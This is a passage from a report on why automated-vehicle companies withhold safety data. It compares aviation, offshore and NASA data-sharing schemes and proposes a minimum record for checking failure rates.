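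Their conclusion about incentives is plausible because it explains why companies that already have suitable tools still don't share. The interviews are weaker evidence about which reason matters most. Lawyers and executives usually have a say in what a company releases, and they may worry more about lawsuits than engineers do. Sandhaus and colleagues also found their interviewees through professional networks, which they acknowledge may have favoured people willing to talk. Tools can also change a company's incentive to share, for example by hiding a sensor's design so that sharing is less harmful to the company.

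### Which reasons a rule or a tool could remove

Companies have at least six reasons to withhold data. The interviews cover competition, liability, privacy and cost, and the TIGARS report adds security. Companies can also reasonably fear misleading comparisons, given regulators' warnings about disengagement and crash counts.

| Reason | What could reduce it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive value | A rule that makes every company share the same data | The company with the best data gives up more than it receives |
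| Liability | Legal protection for people who report near misses | Crash victims still need evidence, so the protection should not cover crashes |
| Privacy | Blurring faces and removing names and exact places | Analysts lose some useful detail |
| Security | Delaying publication until the company has fixed the weakness | Some weaknesses have no quick fix |
| Cost of curation | A common format, better search tools and public funding | People still have to check and label difficult events |
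| Misleading comparisons | Publishing exposure and failure definitions with the counts | Some readers will ignore them |

Suppose five companies compete, and each one that shares its data loses 3 units of advantage while each of the other four gains 1. If all five share, each gains 4 and loses 3, so all are better off by 1. But a company that keeps its own data while the others share gains 4 and loses nothing, so each has a reason to withhold. A rule that requires all five to share solves this problem.

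A market leader that loses 6 units by sharing would oppose the rule, because it would end up 2 units worse off even if everyone took part. Many interviewees believed that their own company was ahead in some kind of data work, so several companies might oppose the rule for this reason.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier, after a misunderstanding with air traffic control, and narrowly missed the same mountain. The pilots told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

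The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Because the FAA can also punish pilots, it asked NASA to take over. NASA had no regulatory or enforcement role, so it could act as an "honest broker", as *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* puts it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA provided most of its money.

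Pilots, controllers and mechanics have a personal reason to report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, if someone unintentionally breaks a rule and sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but will not fine them or suspend their certificate. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or people with another violation in the previous five years.

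Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. They remove identifying details before a report enters the public database, and NASA destroys the original. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but some have led to fixes. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could find hard to see in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two charts gave conflicting information about a holding pattern and arranged a correction.

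The reports cannot provide a failure rate. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the online database holds only about 7% of the reports received, and expert reviewers choose which ones to include. The total number of reports is not a good measure of safety either, because it also depends on the number of flights. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights.

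A similar scheme for automated vehicles could collect near misses from safety drivers, remote operators and engineers. They would need legal protection from their employers as well as from the regulator, because a useful report might contain trade secrets.

### Pooled flight data

ASRS depends on what people notice and choose to report. Aircraft also record data automatically, and in 2007 the FAA and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) to analyse such data across airlines. The FAA (2021) says the programme began with only a few carriers, manufacturers, and government and labour representatives. They first agreed on governance and on how to remove identifying details.

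MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, safeguards the airlines' data. According to ASIAS, analysts combine them with data from the FAA, manufacturers and public sources. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an early design in which each airline's data stayed on private servers and analysts could query only combined, de-identified data.

The clearest benefit was a common benchmark. Twenty American airlines analysed their own flight recordings, but before 2008 none had a robust way to compare its safety indicators with the rest of the industry. By April 2019 the programme had 47 airlines and 88 operators of business aircraft, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2019).

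*Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* credits ASIAS with helping to improve safety dramatically, but McCollum wrote it for MITRE, and other safety measures changed over the same years. The growth in membership is good evidence that airlines find the programme useful, but much weaker evidence that it prevented accidents.

Outsiders can check very little of this work. The FAA (2025) has since proposed to protect from disclosure certain information that members volunteer through the body that succeeded ASIAS's executive board. Even other government agencies would have to follow a set procedure to obtain it.

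### Equipment failures in the offshore industry

OREDA, the Offshore and Onshore Reliability Data project, began in Norway in 1981 with support from the country's petroleum regulator. Oil companies jointly fund and govern it and supply records of failures and repairs for equipment such as pumps, compressors and valves. Only members can use the detailed database, but anyone can buy the handbook of failure rates, which first appeared in 1984.

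The OREDA handbook gives the number of failures and the hours of service used to calculate its rates, so outsiders have the denominator that ASRS lacks. Its statistical method also allows for differences between installations, a problem that also arises when companies combine the miles of different fleets. Experience from the project contributed to ISO 14224, the international standard for collecting reliability data on this kind of equipment.

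OREDA's members compete to sell oil, not pumps, so they lose little by revealing how often a pump fails. Waymo, by contrast, develops the driving system it would be reporting on. The closest equivalent to OREDA would be a group of taxi firms, haulage companies and insurers that buy or insure driving systems made by others. They could agree on common records and demand the data in their contracts.

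### Errors in NASA's software datasets

Shared data can also mislead a whole field. NASA's Metrics Data Program published measurements of software modules, such as their length and complexity, and labeled each module by whether it had a defect. Many researchers used the data to train models that predict where defects will occur.

*The misuse of the NASA Metrics Data Program data sets for automated software defect prediction* (Gray, Bowes and colleagues, 2011) describes how cleaning all 13 datasets removed between 6% and 90% of the recorded values in each. Many entries appeared more than once, so the same entry could be in both the training and test data. The researchers concluded that most experiments based on these datasets may have produced erroneous findings.

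Suppose a model gives the right answer for 70% of new modules and for every module it has already seen (invented figures). If 30% of the test set repeats the training data, the model scores 79%. Some repeated entries may describe different modules, because two short pieces of code can have identical measurements. Analysts need an identifier for each module to tell these entries from true duplicates.

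In *Data Quality* (2013), Shepperd, Song and colleagues found important differences between two versions of the datasets then in use. Published studies generally gave too little detail about how researchers had prepared the data. Two teams could therefore get different results from a dataset of the same name without either making a mistake in the analysis. Public datasets can remain in use for a long time, as with Musa's failure data, so an error in one may affect research for decades.

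### Four ways to publish

A company can publish its records openly, let selected researchers examine them, give them to a body that publishes only results, or describe hazardous situations without releasing the data behind them.

| Arrangement | Example | What an outsider can verify | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | DR-AIR | Any calculation from the released records, but not what the company left out | Competitors and opposing lawyers can use everything, and the company cannot take it back |
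| Access for vetted researchers | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | The researchers can check original records, and everyone else has to trust them | A leak or an unfavourable finding |
| A trusted body | ASIAS and OREDA | The published results, but not the records behind them | A leak, or competitors working out its figures from the totals |
| Shared scenarios | Safety Pool, the brokerage that Deepen AI announced in 2019 | Whether a system they can test handles the hazard, but not how often it fails on the road | Competitors learn which situations cause trouble |

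Aviation's approach to anonymity would be hard to copy for robotaxis because so few companies run them. Suppose a trusted body reports that two operators together had 30 failures in 10 million miles. If one of them had 12 failures in 6 million miles, it can work out that the other had 18 in 4 million, a rate more than twice its own. A published total for 47 airlines reveals far less about any one of them.

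What researchers can learn from company data depends heavily on the terms of access. OpenAI's investigators corrected a mistaken explanation of the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had set the period they could study. Several people told Sandhaus and colleagues that they would be more willing to share data with academics, because this would help their company's reputation without exposing it much to competitors. Sandhaus and colleagues want universities to refuse agreements that prevent them from publishing enough data for others to repeat the work. This condition is sensible, and it would be stronger if someone other than the company chose the researchers.

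The interviews suggest that sharing scenarios would be more controversial than Deepen AI's World Economic Forum article argued. Finding out which situations to look for can take more work than solving them, and sharing a scenario reveals that knowledge. A pool could reduce the risk by withholding the contributor's name and changing details that do not affect the hazard.

Sandhaus and colleagues also propose a shared simulator in which every company faces the same tests. Companies might cooperate to influence the standards used to judge them, which is also why they should not have the final say over which scenarios the simulator includes.

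Another proposal from the interviews is federated learning, in which companies train a common model without sharing their data. This could improve their products, but outsiders would have nothing new to check.

For automated vehicles, a combination of measures would probably work best. A regulator would require every operator to send its records to a body without enforcement powers, which would publish each company's failures and exposure under its name. Vetted researchers would check samples of the original records. For example, if they reviewed 300 randomly chosen hard-braking events and found no unreported failures, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such events involved one. After fixing a problem, a company would also add the scenario to an open pool so that others could test for the same hazard.

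### Data that researchers still need

Even full access to companies' existing records would leave gaps, because companies collect data for their own purposes. The research agenda in the 2025 National Academies report starts from what a safety argument requires. Machine-learning researchers usually assume someone has already collected the data, while safety engineers have to specify in advance what the data must cover.

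The agenda calls for tools that help engineers identify how existing data vary and compare this with the variation they expect where the component will operate. It also calls for benchmark datasets for several kinds of component, including components that detect unfamiliar inputs, recognise when a system has left its operating domain, or model what a user knows.

Each benchmark would test whether the risk stays acceptable over a range of operational profiles. A company that keeps its own profile private would then only have to show that the profile falls within that range, for instance that the share of pedestrians its cars meet in fog is below a stated limit.

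The National Academies also note that a car can check its predictions of where pedestrians and other vehicles will go against their actual paths within seconds. Companies could therefore record many prediction errors automatically, at much lower cost than labelling images by hand. This would not help with pedestrians the car fails to detect, since it makes no predictions for them.

### A minimum record

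An outsider needs at least the eight fields below to calculate and check a failure rate. Five draw on existing datasets and studies, although two of those need extra detail. The other three are additions. The example failure is invented.

| Field | Invented example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Detector P, version 4.2, in car 117 | DR-AIR's disengagement data identify the manufacturer and the car; the version is an addition |
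| Failure definition | The detector misses a pedestrian within 50 metres in five consecutive images | Zheng and colleagues show that definitions differ between studies |
| Exposure | Version 4.2 drove 410,000 miles and met 5,200 pedestrians at night | DR-AIR includes monthly mileage; the count of pedestrians is an addition |
| Operating conditions | Night, wet country road, 40 miles per hour, safety driver on board | DR-AIR's simulator data record the weather; Sandhaus and colleagues list speed and the safety driver among details missing from public crash data |
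| Outcome | The driver braked and the car did not touch the pedestrian | Federal crash reports record injuries and damage |
| Detection method | The driver took over, and a reviewer confirmed the failure from video | Addition |
| Exclusions | Two cars with faulty recorders, and pedestrians more than 70% hidden | Addition |
| Later corrections | First entered as a precautionary takeover; changed to a detector failure nine days later | Addition, prompted by the problems with NASA's datasets |

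The detection method can change the result considerably. Suppose drivers noticed seven such failures among the 5,200 pedestrians, a rate of 0.13%. The company also reviews a random 500 of these encounters and finds two failures, which suggests about 21 in all, three times the drivers' count. Two failures are too few for a precise estimate, and the true number could be anywhere from the seven that drivers noticed to about 75. But a reader who saw only the drivers' count would not know that it might be far too low.

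The count of pedestrians also has to come from a source other than the detector, such as lidar or human review. Otherwise, the exposure would omit the pedestrians the detector missed.

Companies should publish exposure in a separate file that covers every car and version, including those without failures. DR-AIR already does part of this for disengagements, with separate event and mileage files that analysts can link by manufacturer and vehicle number. Zheng and colleagues also list the vehicle number among the fields for collisions, but explain elsewhere that the collision data identify only the manufacturer, so analysts can't match a collision to the mileage of the car involved.

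A company can supply all eight fields without revealing much of its design. The version can be an arbitrary code, as long as every change to the software gets a new one. The public file can list "country road" and "night" instead of an exact location and time. Unlike ASRS, the company or a trusted body should keep the originals, because nobody can settle a dispute over a correction without them.
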